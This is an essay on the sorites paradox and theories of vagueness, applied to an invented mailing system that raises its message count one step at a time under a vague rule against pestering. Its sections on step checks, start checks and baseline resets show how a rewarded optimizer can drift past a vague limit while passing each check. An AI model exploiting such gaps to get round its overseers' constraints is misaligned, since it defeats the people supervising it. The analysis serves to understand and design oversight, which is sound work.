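# Tolerance, the heap paradox and how an optimizer drifts from a vague intention by small steps

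## What makes a word or an intention vague

The sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, is an ancient argument that starts with an obvious truth about a few grains of wheat and reaches an absurd conclusion by steps that each look harmless. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap, and historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the Megarian school in the fourth century BC. Philosophers have mostly treated it as a puzzle about language and logic, but it also matters in practice. Anyone who gains a little from each harmless-looking step has a reason to take all of them, and may end up at the absurd conclusion. This holds for any optimizer, meaning any person, program or training process that repeatedly picks the option that scores highest on some measure.

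### Vague words and the heap

A vague predicate is a word or description with borderline cases and no evident sharp boundary, such as "bald", "old" or "heap". A borderline case is one to which the predicate neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. The borderline region usually has unclear edges too. Twilight lies between day and night, yet people are as unsure when twilight begins as when day ends.

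The paradox needs a sorites series, which is a row of cases, each slightly different from the last, running from a clear instance of a predicate to a clear non-instance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the cases must lie in order along whatever dimension decides the matter (for "heap", the number of grains), and neighbours must differ only slightly or not noticeably at all. Take the predicate "does not make a heap" and a series from one grain to a million. The conditional form of the paradox then runs:

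- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
- If two grains do not make a heap, then three grains do not.
- And so on, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million grains do not.
- Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, modus ponens, which lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B", and it applies that rule 999,999 times. It works equally well in the other direction: a million grains make a heap, taking one away cannot matter, and so a single grain makes a heap.

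The induction form replaces the long list of conditionals with one general premise. A one-day-old human being is a child, and for every number n, if a human being is a child at n days old, then they are still a child at n + 1 days. It follows by mathematical induction that a person of 36,500 days, about a hundred years, is a child. The natural reply is to reject the general premise, and the logician George Boolos pointed out a separate reason to do so, which is that it also implies the ludicrous conditional "if a one-day-old is a child, then a 36,500-day-old is a child". But in classical logic, if it is false that every step preserves childhood, then some step fails to preserve it. The series would then have a cutoff, a day on which a person is a child although the same person is not a child one day later, and hardly anyone who uses the word "child" supposes that it has one.

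### Tolerance

The conditionals are appealing because of a feature that the philosopher Crispin Wright, in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975), called tolerance. Suppose a predicate F stops applying to anything that changes enough in some respect φ, as "heap" does with size and "child" does with degree of maturity. F is tolerant with respect to φ if there is also some positive amount of change in φ that never affects whether F applies. The tolerance principle for vague words is the claim that if a vague predicate applies to one case, it applies to any case that differs from it by a small enough amount.

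Words may not really be tolerant in this sense. *Language-Mastery and the Sorites Paradox* (Wright, 1976) raises this doubt with the example of two neighbouring states that have agreed to have a border but not where it runs. Nobody would infer that a traveller in one country can always take a step towards the other without leaving the first. Perhaps "heap" is similar, and its vagueness shows only that its definition is incomplete.

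Wright argues that the way people use these words already rules out a sharp line. "Heap" is a word for rough judgement. If someone is told to pour out a heap of sand, it would be ridiculous to count the grains to decide whether they had obeyed. If casual observation alone is to settle whether the word applies, then two piles that casual observation cannot tell apart must receive the same verdict, so removing one grain can never change it. People learn "red" and "yellow" from samples and then apply them from memory, without a chart, which they could not do if differences too slight to remember ever affected whether the words applied. With "child" the reason is social. Adults expect a moral sense of a child that they do not expect of an infant, and it would be unfair to make such a difference in duties depend on a heartbeat's difference in age.

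A fourth consideration, which does not depend on weak memory or convenience, starts from the assumption that one can tell the colour of a thing just by looking. If so, any two patches that look exactly alike must share a colour word. But one can arrange patches from red to orange so that each looks exactly like its neighbours while the two ends plainly differ. "Red" must then apply to every patch, including the orange ones.

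Wright also considers whether the problem comes from forcing a yes-or-no answer on something that comes in degrees. A shrinking pile may gradually become less of a heap, with no single point at which it stops being one. Wright replies that a speaker must still either apply the word or withhold it. There must therefore be some notion of when applying the word is on balance justified, and all the earlier reasons suggest that this notion is tolerant too.

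If that is right, following the rules for such words to the end leads to contradiction, yet people use the words successfully every day. Wright concludes that competent speech cannot consist simply in following such rules. The 1975 paper compares this to tax law, which may work well only because public-spirited citizens don't exploit its loopholes. Speakers similarly decline to reason their way from a heap to a single grain. An optimizer rewarded at each step lacks this restraint unless someone builds it in. However, Beall observes in *Vague Intensions* that most theories of vagueness reject the general principle that words are tolerant without limit.

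### What vagueness is not

People ordinarily use "vague" for several things that do not lead to the paradox, including ambiguity. "Child" can mean a son or daughter of any age, or it can mean a young person, and a speaker can clear up the confusion by saying which. The second meaning would still have borderline cases. A speaker who declares that "child" means anyone under eighteen has introduced a sharper term for some special purpose, rather than discovered what the old word meant.

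Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, distinguishes vagueness, ambiguity and generality by giving "nice" invented meanings that apply to numbers. If the only rules are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not, the meaning has a gap that leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. Fine counts this gap as vagueness. If "nice" has two separate definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it is ambiguous, and 15 is nice in only one sense. If it just means "above 15", it is merely general, because it covers infinitely many numbers but leaves no doubt about any of them. As Wright points out, a gap like the one in the first example can have sharp edges. The paradox cannot arise there, because the lowest clearly nice number is 16. "Heap" has no evident boundary on either side of its undecided cases.

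Vagueness also differs from ordinary ignorance of the facts. Counting Mary's siblings settles whether she has 11, but it may not settle whether she has "many", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Some cases are borderline only relative to a method. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese may calculate his body mass index and then consult a weight-for-height chart, and each method will settle some cases that the previous one left open. No method could settle an absolute borderline case. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had such cases in mind in a 1902 dictionary entry, which attributed the uncertainty to the speaker's indeterminate habits of language rather than to the interpreter's ignorance. Some philosophers regard vagueness as a special kind of ignorance, about where a hidden line falls, but they agree that counting siblings or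 grains will not remove it.

### Vague aims and instructions

An intention is vague when its conditions of success have borderline cases. The order to pour out a heap of sand expresses a vague intention, because no particular grain completes the heap. An intention can be unspecific without being vague in this sense. Fine gives the example of a house guest who intends "to leave some day next week", where it is clear enough which departures would fulfil the plan.

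The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think that most human aims are of this type. Their main case, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, is writing a book. How good the book must be and how long its author may reasonably take are both vague. Finishing requires many small actions, but skipping any one of them would not have prevented the book from getting written. A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), objects that it would be strange to aim at a vague level of sufficiency, and that such aims are better described as graded. The objection is plausible for an author who just wants the book to be as good as possible. It is less plausible for limits on conduct, which people commonly state as a line to stay behind. Spencer (2022) repeats an example of such a limit from the philosopher Schoenfield, in which a father watching his two-year-old in a park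 may look away for one second but not for five minutes. A series of diversions, each a second longer than the last, connects the two.

An instruction to a machine has the same borderline cases as the words in it. A designer can give the machine a sharp rule by replacing a vague word with a number, such as a cap of 12 messages a month. But the cap is a stipulation, like defining "child" as "under eighteen", and there may be nothing in the original intention that favours 12 over 13. A designer can also train the machine on people's judgements, but these are firm at the two ends of the series and become hesitant or contradictory in the middle, where the machine most needs them.

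Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, trace disputes over what an AI system should do to vagueness in its specification, which defines its task and includes its sensors, its model of the world and the mathematical statement of its goals. They match three philosophical accounts of vagueness to three current responses to the problem. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour proceed as though a correct boundary already existed and more data would reveal it. Critics who reject a system outright, as some do with facial recognition, hold that no single scheme can represent everybody's values. Work on fairness between social groups treats the boundary as fixed by how a community uses words. Dobbe and colleagues consider each response partial. In their view, mathematics alone cannot remove the vagueness, so developers should deliberate with the people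 a system affects and leave them room to dissent. Their notion of vagueness is wider than the one the heap illustrates, because it includes conflicts between groups with different values, which would persist even if every word had a precise meaning. The paper gives good reason to expect vague specifications, but it does not explain what happens when a system moves by small steps within one.

### The mailing example

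In an invented example, a company tells an automated system to get sign-ups without pestering its subscribers. The system starts with two messages a month and can raise the number by one at a time. Each extra message brings more sign-ups. Two messages a month are clearly fine, and a hundred, which is more than three a day, are clearly pestering. The borderline cases lie between roughly 10 and 30. These limits can only be approximate, because the borderline region has no sharp edges either.

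These cases form a sorites series. Two messages a month do not pester anyone. If two do not, neither do three, and after 98 such steps we conclude that a hundred do not either. Wright's reasons for tolerance apply here fairly well. Subscribers judge by a general impression of their inbox and seldom count, so a person who received 17 messages last month and 18 this month is unlikely to notice the difference. "Pestering" is also a criticism, and one more message seems too small a change to make a blameless sender blameworthy.

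A philosopher who adds grains of wheat to a heap gains nothing from the next grain, but the mailing system is rewarded for each increase in messages and will continue as long as it judges the next increase acceptable. This leaves two questions: how a system told not to pester anybody comes to send a hundred messages a month, and which of the 98 increases, if any, was the wrong one.

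## How permitted small steps add up

The mailing system can go from 2 messages a month to 100 without making any change that anybody would call large. The mathematics behind this is short and applies to sharp rules as well as vague ones.

### All or none

Take a predicate, a collection of cases and a step size, and assume two things:

- Tolerance: if two cases differ by no more than one step, the predicate applies to both or to neither.
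- Connectedness: a finite chain of such steps joins any two cases.

Suppose the predicate applies to some case A, and let B be any other case. A finite chain of steps connects A to B. By tolerance, if the predicate applies to one case in the chain, it also applies to the next, so it applies to B. Since B could be any case, the predicate applies to every case or to none.

So if 2 messages a month do not pester people and 100 do, the verdict changes at one or more of the 98 steps between them, just as classical logic required a cutoff for "child". The proof does not show where the verdict changes.

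Beall describes the conflict as one between "Full Tolerance", the appearance that vague predicates have no cutoffs, and "Utility", the appearance that they mark real distinctions. No theory keeps both in this simple form. Beall keeps Full Tolerance and accepts that a fully tolerant predicate is never true of anything. On this view, the words people use to describe the world are sharp ones that merely sound the same as the tolerant ones. An instruction containing a fully tolerant "pestering" would be useless to the mailing system, since the word would not distinguish 2 messages from 100.

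Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, apply the proof to any system that responds to stimuli, so it does not depend on language either. Their version makes explicit a further assumption, which they call supervenience, that the same stimulus always gets the same response. As *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites* (2016) states the result, supervenience is possible only if we give up tolerance or connectedness.

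Dropping any one of the three assumptions can stop the mailing system. A cap on messages drops tolerance. The company could instead drop connectedness by offering only a monthly, a weekly or a daily mailing, so that every change is big enough for somebody to judge. Or it could drop supervenience and let the verdict depend on how the system reached its present number. *Tolerance and the distributed sorites* discusses a rather similar proposal about heaps, that one may always take away a single grain but must not make a habit of it. Two identical heaps might then need different treatment because someone had already been taking grains from one of them. This is an odd view of heaps but a sensible way to supervise a machine, if somebody keeps a record of earlier changes.

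People also break supervenience without meaning to. The same person may call 17 messages pestering on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov suggest that a stimulus determines only the probability of each response. Tolerance still fails, however. If the probability of the answer "pestering" rises from 0 at 2 messages to 1 at 100, the 98 changes add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/98 or more, about one percentage point. A survey might need tens of thousands of respondents to detect a difference that small.

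### When there is no next case

Messages come in whole numbers, but height and colour vary continuously. The paradox still arises for them, even though between any two heights there is another and so no height comes "next". Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan showed this in *A Topological Sorites* (2010), and *Vagueness: Two Myths* (Watson, 2026) summarizes their argument. For a continuous quantity, tolerance means that every case has some vicinity, possibly a very small one, in which all cases get the same verdict. A set is open if each member has a vicinity lying wholly inside it, so tolerance would make the cases that fit the predicate one open set and the cases that do not fit it another. But the space is connected, which means that it cannot be divided into two non-empty, non-overlapping open sets, so one of the two must be empty.

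The same reasoning works without the topology. Let the mailing rate be any real number from 2 to 100, as an average over several months might be, and assume that 2 is acceptable. Let r be the highest point such that every rate from 2 up to but not including r is acceptable. Then r is acceptable too, because otherwise the rates just below it would also be unacceptable. If r were less than 100, the rates just above it would be acceptable as well, and r would not be the highest such point. So r is 100, and every rate from 2 to 100 is acceptable.

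Shrinking the steps does not save tolerance. A system that starts at 16 and adds a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, will never cross a line at 17. But 17 is still a possible rate, and if it is unacceptable while every rate just below it is acceptable, tolerance fails there. This is an instance of a general result in *Sorites without vagueness I*: if a response depends only on the stimulus and is not the same throughout a connected space, then at some points it varies within every vicinity, however small.

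Watson gives a version closer to the original heap. It uses one fixed small distance for all cases and requires only that finitely many jumps of that size or less connect any two cases. In steps of a hundredth of a message, going from 2 to 100 takes 9,800 jumps. The fixed distance matters if we allow only rates that are fractions. A line at the square root of 300, about 17.3, then falls between the fractions, and each fraction has some vicinity on its own side of the line. But no single distance works for all of them, because there are fractions as close to the line as we like. Watson's version also covers predicates that depend on several things. "Pestering" depends on the length, tone and timing of messages as well as their number, and a chain can change each of these a little in turn.

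Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, objects that Weber and Colyvan's argument may support the opposite conclusion, that such paradoxes cannot arise in a cohesive space. The heap is puzzling because a modest claim about neighbours leads to an absurd claim about the whole row. In a connected space, however, assuming tolerance everywhere is very close to assuming that there is no division. This seems a fair point about how puzzling the continuous version is. Even if Rizza is right, no rule can be tolerant everywhere and still draw a distinction.

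Watson objects that people never believed in exceptionless tolerance. They believe something more like "speeds a tiny bit different from a fast one are still fast", a generic claim like "dogs bark" that survives a few exceptions. No paradox follows, because the chain may include an exception. This is a plausible account of what people believe, but it offers little reassurance about an optimizer. If exactly one of the 98 increases is bad, a reviewer who approves one chosen at random will be right 97 times out of 98, but a system that makes all 98 is certain to make the bad one. Watson also cites Susanne Bobzien's suggestion that people start from a weaker thought, that there is no step where the verdict clearly changes, and wrongly infer that there is no step where it changes. If the weaker thought is true, a reviewer who blocks only clear violations would block nothing.

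### Luce's cups of coffee

Economists ran into a similar difficulty with preferences. They generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, pointed out that this requires people to distinguish perfectly between levels of utility (how good each option is for them), which they cannot do.

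In *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, Suzuki (2010) quotes Luce's counterexample to the claim that indifference is transitive. A person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first cup has one cube, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The person will be indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

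Luce replaced the usual ranking with a semiorder, which has a built-in threshold. In its standard numerical form, a person prefers a to b only if u(a) > u(b) + δ, where u is utility and δ is the just noticeable difference. If the utilities differ by δ or less, the person is indifferent. Suppose each extra hundredth of a cube lowers utility by 1 and δ is 5. Numbering the cups from 0, the drinker is indifferent between cups 0 and 5 and between cups 5 and 6, but prefers cup 0 to cup 6. Indifference is therefore not transitive, although preference still is.

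Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later defined semiorders without numbers, by three conditions:

- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- If someone prefers w to x and y to z, they also prefer w to z or y to x.
- If someone prefers w to x and x to y, then for any option z they prefer w to z or z to y.

With coffee, the last condition holds because if someone prefers cup w to x and x to y, then w and y are more than 2δ apart, so no cup can be within δ of both. Scott and Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences meet these conditions exactly when some u and δ represent them.

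When the difference between two neighbours falls below the threshold, comparing both with a more distant third option can still reveal it. *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (Dziewulski, 2016) describes a theorem of Luce's that uses such comparisons to recover the underlying order. For example, cups 0 and 1 taste the same, but the drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 6 and is indifferent between cup 1 and cup 6, which shows that cup 0 is slightly better than cup 1.

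The same problem arises for machines. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* describes a robot whose sweetness sensor gives one reading for 0 to 9 grains of sugar, another for 10 to 19, and so on. If the sensor is perfectly reliable, "same reading" is transitive, but the robot distinguishes 9 grains from 10, so tolerance fails there. If the sensor is slightly unreliable, it makes sense for the robot to report two cups as equally sweet when their readings differ by at most one. Cups one grain apart then always count as equal, but the reports are no longer transitive, even though each cup holds an exact number of grains.

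Dziewulski also estimated thresholds from supermarket scanner records. Of 494 households, 396 made purchases that no standard utility function could explain. Among these households, the median just noticeable difference was about 7 per cent of the size of a grocery bundle. This figure comes from inconsistent purchases, not from a direct test of what people notice, so it is only a rough guide. Still, 11 successive increases of slightly under 7 per cent double a quantity.

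*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) applies the threshold model to machine learning programs that infer what people want from how they compare options. If people compare only neighbouring options, they will report no noticeable difference every time, and the program will learn nothing about which end of the row they prefer.

### Random steps and rewarded steps

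Unlike Luce's drinker, who has no reason to move along the row of cups, an optimizer has a reason to take each step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an everyday example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, in which a dieter does not care about the difference one chocolate will make to their weight. Because the dieter enjoys chocolate, they have a reason to eat one and then a reason to eat the next.

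Someone who weighs two things, each with its own threshold, can therefore prefer a small step rather than be indifferent to it. Suppose the company values each extra message at 1 for the sign-ups it brings and counts the annoyance as a loss of 2, but overlooks the annoyance when two options differ by five messages or fewer. It then prefers 7 messages to 2, and 12 to 7. When it compares 12 with 2 directly, it notices the annoyance, weighs a loss of 20 against a gain of 10, and prefers 2, so its preferences form a cycle. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) sets out a more general result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. With a single criterion and a threshold, only indifference is intransitive, as with the coffee, but with several criteria even strict preferences can form a cycle. The self-torturer, an imaginary patient who accepts money for each imperceptible increase in pain,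 is in much the same position as the company.

Small steps do far less damage when no reward directs them. If the mailing system raised or lowered the number of messages by one at random, and the number could fall below zero, the steps would mostly cancel out. The square of the sum of 98 such steps averages 98, because each step's square is 1 and the products of different steps are positive as often as negative, so they average to zero. The typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is therefore √98, or about 10 messages, compared with 98 if every step goes in the rewarded direction. The chance of 98 random steps all going up is about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹.

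The gap widens over time because random drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, while directed drift grows in proportion to it. At one step a month, the rewarded system reaches 100 messages in a little over eight years. A random one would need 9,604 steps, or about 800 years, for its typical distance from the starting point to reach 98 messages. Even if the reward works imperfectly, so that 60 per cent of steps go up and 40 per cent go down, the average rise is about 20 messages after 98 steps, enough to take the system from 2 into the borderline region, and 98 messages after 490 steps.

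### Checking against the last state or the first

A company that wants to keep its system under control will probably check each change. A step check compares each new state only with the previous one. "At most one more than last month" is a step check, and the mailing system passes it 98 times in a row. A start check compares each new state with the original one. "At most five above the original" lets the system go from 2 to 7 and stops it at the sixth step, which would have sent 8.

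A step check limits only how fast the system drifts. If each of n steps has size at most s, the total distance is at most n × s, a limit that grows as long as the system runs. An optimizer that takes steps of size s in the same direction reaches this limit. Under a start check, the distance never exceeds the allowance, however many steps the system takes. Some methods of training AI models use a step check, limiting how far each update can move the model from the version just before it.

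A start check has its own drawbacks. Like any cap, it draws a stipulated line, here between 7 messages and 8. The all-or-none proof shows that any rule based on the number alone must draw a line somewhere if it allows 2 and forbids 100. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov argue that such choices are arbitrary but pose no problem for classical logic. In practice, the check also blocks changes people want. Subscribers may ask for a daily bulletin, or the original 2 messages may have been too few. A start check relies on the first state being a good guide to what is acceptable, but sometimes that state is just where the system happened to begin.

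The natural remedy, letting somebody approve a new starting point from time to time, can bring the problem back. If the company resets the baseline every year to whatever the system is then sending, the start check becomes a step check with steps of five, and the system reaches 100 in the twentieth year. Resetting is safer if the person who approves it compares the proposed baseline with the first one and asks whether subscribers would have agreed to the whole change at once. The check also has to measure the right things, because a system limited to 7 messages can still make each one a little longer and more insistent than the last.

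An optimizer that is free to jump can skip these small steps. If the mailing system can choose any number up to 100 and sign-ups rise all the way, it will pick 100 immediately. The fault then is that the system is rewarded for sign-ups without counting the annoyance, which has nothing to do with tolerance. A step check would stop that jump, and so would almost anyone who looked at it. Drift by small steps matters when the search is local, meaning the system tries only options close to its present one, or when someone checks or approves each change separately. A local search may also stop early. If the forty-first message drove away more subscribers than it won, the system would settle at 40, which is well past the borderline cases.

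## Theories on which one step is the first bad one

Epistemicists and supervaluationists both keep classical reasoning and reject the tolerance principle as a general claim. They agree that if the mailing system may send 2 messages a month but not 100, then at some point one more message turns an acceptable number into an unacceptable one. Epistemicists think this happens at a definite number that nobody can discover. Supervaluationists think it is true that there is such a number, but not true of any particular number that it is the one.

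### A hidden line

Epistemicism is the view that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Roy Sorensen defended it in 1988, and Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) is its best-known statement. Williamson holds that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap, and that we can never know which grain. Suppose the mailing system can acceptably send at most 19 messages a month. Then 19 messages do not pester people and 20 do, although nobody can tell that the line falls there. Every statement of the form "n messages a month are pestering" is either true or false, a principle known as bivalence. The paradox fails because one of its conditionals, "if 19 messages are acceptable, then 20 are", is false.

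In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1994) asks epistemicists to explain why we should believe that vague words have sharp boundaries and why we cannot find them.

Williamson argues that anyone who denies bivalence falls into contradiction. It seems safe to say that the sentence "17 messages are pestering" is true if and only if 17 messages are pestering. Now suppose someone calls 17 a borderline case and infers that neither the sentence nor its negation is true. Since the sentence is not true, 17 messages are not pestering. Since the negation is not true either, it is not the case that 17 messages are not pestering, which contradicts the previous conclusion.

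Wright offers two ways out. Someone who thinks that some sentences lack truth values can read "if and only if" in a weaker sense, on which the two sides are always true together but may otherwise differ. In a borderline case, "17 messages are pestering" then has no truth value, while "it is true that 17 messages are pestering" is false, so the contradiction does not follow. Wright prefers to deny that a borderline case is one where neither answer is true. If Jones is borderline bald, one competent judge may call him bald and another may not, without either making a mistake. Being borderline must therefore be compatible with either answer, as an unsettled question is. Wright admits that this openness still needs a full account, but the argument from bivalence does not seem strong enough to rule it out.

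Sorensen argues from the size of the steps. Even a believer in tolerance agrees that a big enough change matters. A short man who grew by ten thousand millimetres would certainly no longer be short. But if a step of n millimetres can make the difference, it seems that a step of n − 1 can too, and so on down to a single millimetre. Anyone who stops partway must accept an exact smallest step that matters, which is another hidden line.

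Wright gives a stronger version that does not rely on what seems right. It is in effect the all-or-none proof run from the other end, shrinking the jump from 98 messages to one. Wright points out that ruling out tolerance this way does not show that a word has a hidden line, because supervaluationists and others also reject tolerance and deny that vagueness consists in it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a further argument, about betting. Someone who is sure about each of the 98 increases from 2 messages to 100 could bet, each time, that this increase does not start the pestering. If 2 messages are fine and 100 are not, one of the bets must lose, even if the bookmaker cannot say which. So each candidate must have some small probability of being the first bad step. If we spread our belief evenly over the 21 numbers from 10 to 30 as possible last acceptable numbers, each gets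 a little under 5 per cent. People tend to round such small probabilities down to zero, even though together they must add up to one.

Stephen Schiffer replies that the ordinary rules of probability do not apply to vague statements. Hartry Field adds that a rational man cannot even fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age. Field seems right about how people feel. A subscriber may resent the twentieth message but will hardly wonder whether it was the first to count as pestering. A company that faces a fine for pestering might wonder that, though it probably fears a court's decision rather than a fact about what the word means.

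### The margin for error

Williamson argues that we do not know where the line is because inexact knowledge in general requires a margin for error. Someone who estimates a crowd's size by eye, for example, may know that it holds more than a hundred people without knowing the exact number. A person knows that a case fits a description only if very similar cases fit it too. Otherwise the person could easily have made the same judgement about a similar case that does not fit, and is right only by luck.

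Suppose again that 19 is the last acceptable number, and that people's judgement of what is acceptable is reliable only to within 2 messages. They can then know that a number is acceptable only if the number two above it is also acceptable. They can know that 17 is acceptable, because 19 is. They cannot know this of 18, because 20 is pestering and they cannot reliably tell 18 and 20 apart. Similarly, they can know that a number is pestering only if the number two below it is also pestering, so the first number they can know to be pestering is 22. Of the numbers in between, 18 and 19 are acceptable and 20 and 21 are not, but nobody can know this of any of the four. The system knows exactly how many messages it sends, so the margin does not come from miscounting. To make everything from about 10 to about 30 borderline, as in the original example, the margin would have to be about 10 messages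 instead of 2.

This helps to explain why tolerance seems true. Nobody will ever find two neighbouring numbers and know that the first is acceptable and the second is not, because people know only that numbers up to 17 are acceptable and that numbers from 22 up are not. Tolerance also closely resembles a true principle, which is that if someone knows a number is acceptable, the next number is acceptable too. If someone knows that 17 is acceptable, then 18 is acceptable. But it does not follow that anyone knows this about 18 without relying on the principle, so their judgement does not give them the knowledge they need to apply the principle again. The paradox arises when people drop the word "know" and apply the principle 98 times.

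A cautious system could send only as many messages as it knows to be acceptable, so it would stop at 17. But it could not follow this rule exactly, because it may be unable to tell what it knows. If the same margin of 2 applies to judgements about its own knowledge, it knows that it knows only up to 15. Each further level of knowledge that a designer requires lowers the limit by another 2, so at the eighth level the system could send only 3 messages.

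The margin for error shows that people would not find a line if there were one, but that is no reason to think there is one. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*, argue that the margin for error does not adequately explain even our ignorance. They say that some kinds of vagueness do not fit Williamson's model of inexact knowledge. They also point out that physics includes a kind of unremovable inexactness that physicists do not commonly treat as ignorance.

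Baumgaertner raises a different objection in *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals*. Someone looking at a spectrum from orange to red doesn't know where orange ends, and also can't bring themselves to believe that it ends at any particular place. Baumgaertner suggests that classifying moves the line, and illustrates this with two simple programs that sort people into "middle-aged" and the rest. Each starts with the examples 40, 47 and 50 and accepts any age within five years of that range, so from 35 to 55. The first program discards each case after judging it, while the second adds it to the list of examples. When the second program is given someone aged 53, it accepts them, and its upper limit rises from 55 to 58. The program's boundary is always sharp, but searching near the boundary shifts it. Baumgaertner proves that the more flexible the categories in such a model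 are, the less precisely the system can locate their edges.

The second program would make a bad reviewer for the mailing system. Suppose the reviewer starts at 2 messages and accepts anything up to five above the highest number approved so far. It would refuse 8 at first, but if the system asks for 3, then 4, then 5 and so on, each approval raises the limit by one, and the reviewer will eventually approve 100. In Baumgaertner's model a rival category such as "elderly" can take cases back, so a reviewer who also kept examples of pestering in mind might stop the system somewhere. The model works whether or not words have hidden lines. It is a reply to the argument that there is no line because nobody can find it, but it does not support the epistemicist's claim that there is one.

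### How use could fix a number

Most philosophers find epistemicism hard to believe because words get their meanings from how people use them, and people use "pestering" roughly and inconsistently. It is hard to see how such use could have made 19 acceptable and 20 not.

Williamson replies that meaning depends on use, even though we cannot calculate it from use. The line depends on how a great many speakers are disposed to apply the word, and a small change in those dispositions might move it. He compares this to long-range weather, which depends entirely on physical conditions although no forecaster can work it out from them. Use might also be evenly balanced, with as much in favour of calling 20 messages pestering as against. Williamson holds that a statement is false if nothing makes it true, so 20 messages would not be pestering. The choice of words therefore matters. If the company had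 told the system to send only welcome messages, the same balance would make "20 messages are welcome" false, and the system would have to stop sooner.

Williamson's 1996 paper *What makes it a heap?* traces much of the resistance to epistemicism back to a hidden assumption. People suppose that if they knew all the precise scientific facts, such as the number and position of the grains, they could work out whether the grains make a heap. Epistemicists deny this, because the precise facts may settle the matter without anybody being able to work out the answer from them.

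Diana Raffman objects that there is more mystery here than Williamson allows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her objection, we would have to know which rule leads from use to boundaries, and we could confirm a rule only by checking that it gave the right boundaries. Since nobody can know the boundaries, nobody can know the rule either. The comparison with weather is weakest here, because forecasters know much of the physics and can check a forecast by waiting. Some epistemicists add that the world may help fix a word's boundary, because some boundaries are more natural to refer to than others. This could be true of "gold" or "water", but there is no obvious natural boundary near 19 messages a month.

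Watson, who also defends a rough tolerance that allows exceptions, tries to keep bivalence without a sharp line between true and false cases. On Watson's revised epistemicism, every borderline statement is true or false, but the true and false ones are scattered through the borderline region. The model is a printed strip that shades from black to white but consists entirely of black and white dots. The proportion of black dots falls gradually, so there is no place where black ends and white begins. Watson thinks that how people use a word fixes its meaning completely but chaotically, because their verdicts on borderline cases are chaotic. Older epistemicists think that use fixes meaning in an orderly way, and most of their opponents think that use leaves it partly unfixed.

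For the mailing system this would mean that 14 messages might be pestering, 15 acceptable and 16 pestering again. With whole numbers there must still be a first bad step, but it would not mark a boundary, since the next step could make the system acceptable again. This is hard to accept if the messages differ only in number. Watson notes, correctly, that a man with more hairs can be balder than a man with fewer if the hairs grow in different places, but this does not show that adding a hair to the same head can make a man bald. Watson also says that an imaginary jury of ideally competent speakers settles the facts. A statement is false if the jury agrees that it is false, and otherwise true. But if the jury divides over 17 messages, both "17 messages are pestering" and "17 messages are not pestering" come out true. The rule would have to apply to only one statement of each such pair, and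 Watson does not say which.

According to the older kind of epistemicism, the mailing system went wrong because it relied on the assumption that one more message never matters. If the line is at 19 messages, the mistake was the eighteenth increase, from 19 to 20. Nobody could have identified that increase, before or afterwards, however many subscribers the company surveyed.

### Every way of drawing the line

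Supervaluationists think that people have left the meaning of "pestering" partly undecided, and that there is no hidden fact about where the line falls. On their view, a statement is true if it would be true however people settled the meaning. Fine worked out this theory in detail in 1975, and Rosanna Keefe defended it in a book in 2000.

An admissible sharpening makes a vague word completely precise without contradicting what it already means. It has to get the clear cases right, so no admissible sharpening of "pestering" counts 2 messages as pestering or 100 as acceptable. It also has to preserve the connections between cases. In Fine's example, if Herbert counts as bald, so must a man with fewer hairs, and in the same way, if 17 messages are pestering, 18 must be too. A statement is true, or "super-true", if it is true on every admissible sharpening, and false if it is false on every one.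 If it is true on some and false on others, it has no truth value.

Suppose "pestering" has exactly 21 admissible sharpenings, one for each possible last acceptable number from 10 to 30. We can determine a statement's status by counting the sharpenings on which it is true.

| Statement | Sharpenings on which it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 messages are acceptable | 21 | True |
| 17 messages are acceptable | 14 | Neither true nor false |
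| If 17 messages are acceptable, so are 18 | 20 | Neither true nor false |
| The step from 17 to 18 is the first bad one | 1 | Neither true nor false |
| Some step is the first bad one | 21 | True |
| One more message never makes the difference | 0 | False |
| 31 messages are acceptable | 0 | False |

The general premise of the paradox is false, because on every sharpening some increase breaks it, but none of the 98 separate conditionals is false. Seventy-seven are true, and the other 21 each fail on only one sharpening. A person who examines the conditionals one at a time will find none to reject, which partly explains why the paradox is persuasive.

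Fine gives two further reasons why people find the general premise attractive. The first is that any number proposed as the exception would seem arbitrary. This happens with precise matters too. It sounds equally plausible that if n straws do not break a camel's back, n + 1 will not, although some straw does break it. The second is that the exception is at a different place on each sharpening, so no single increase stands out as the exception.

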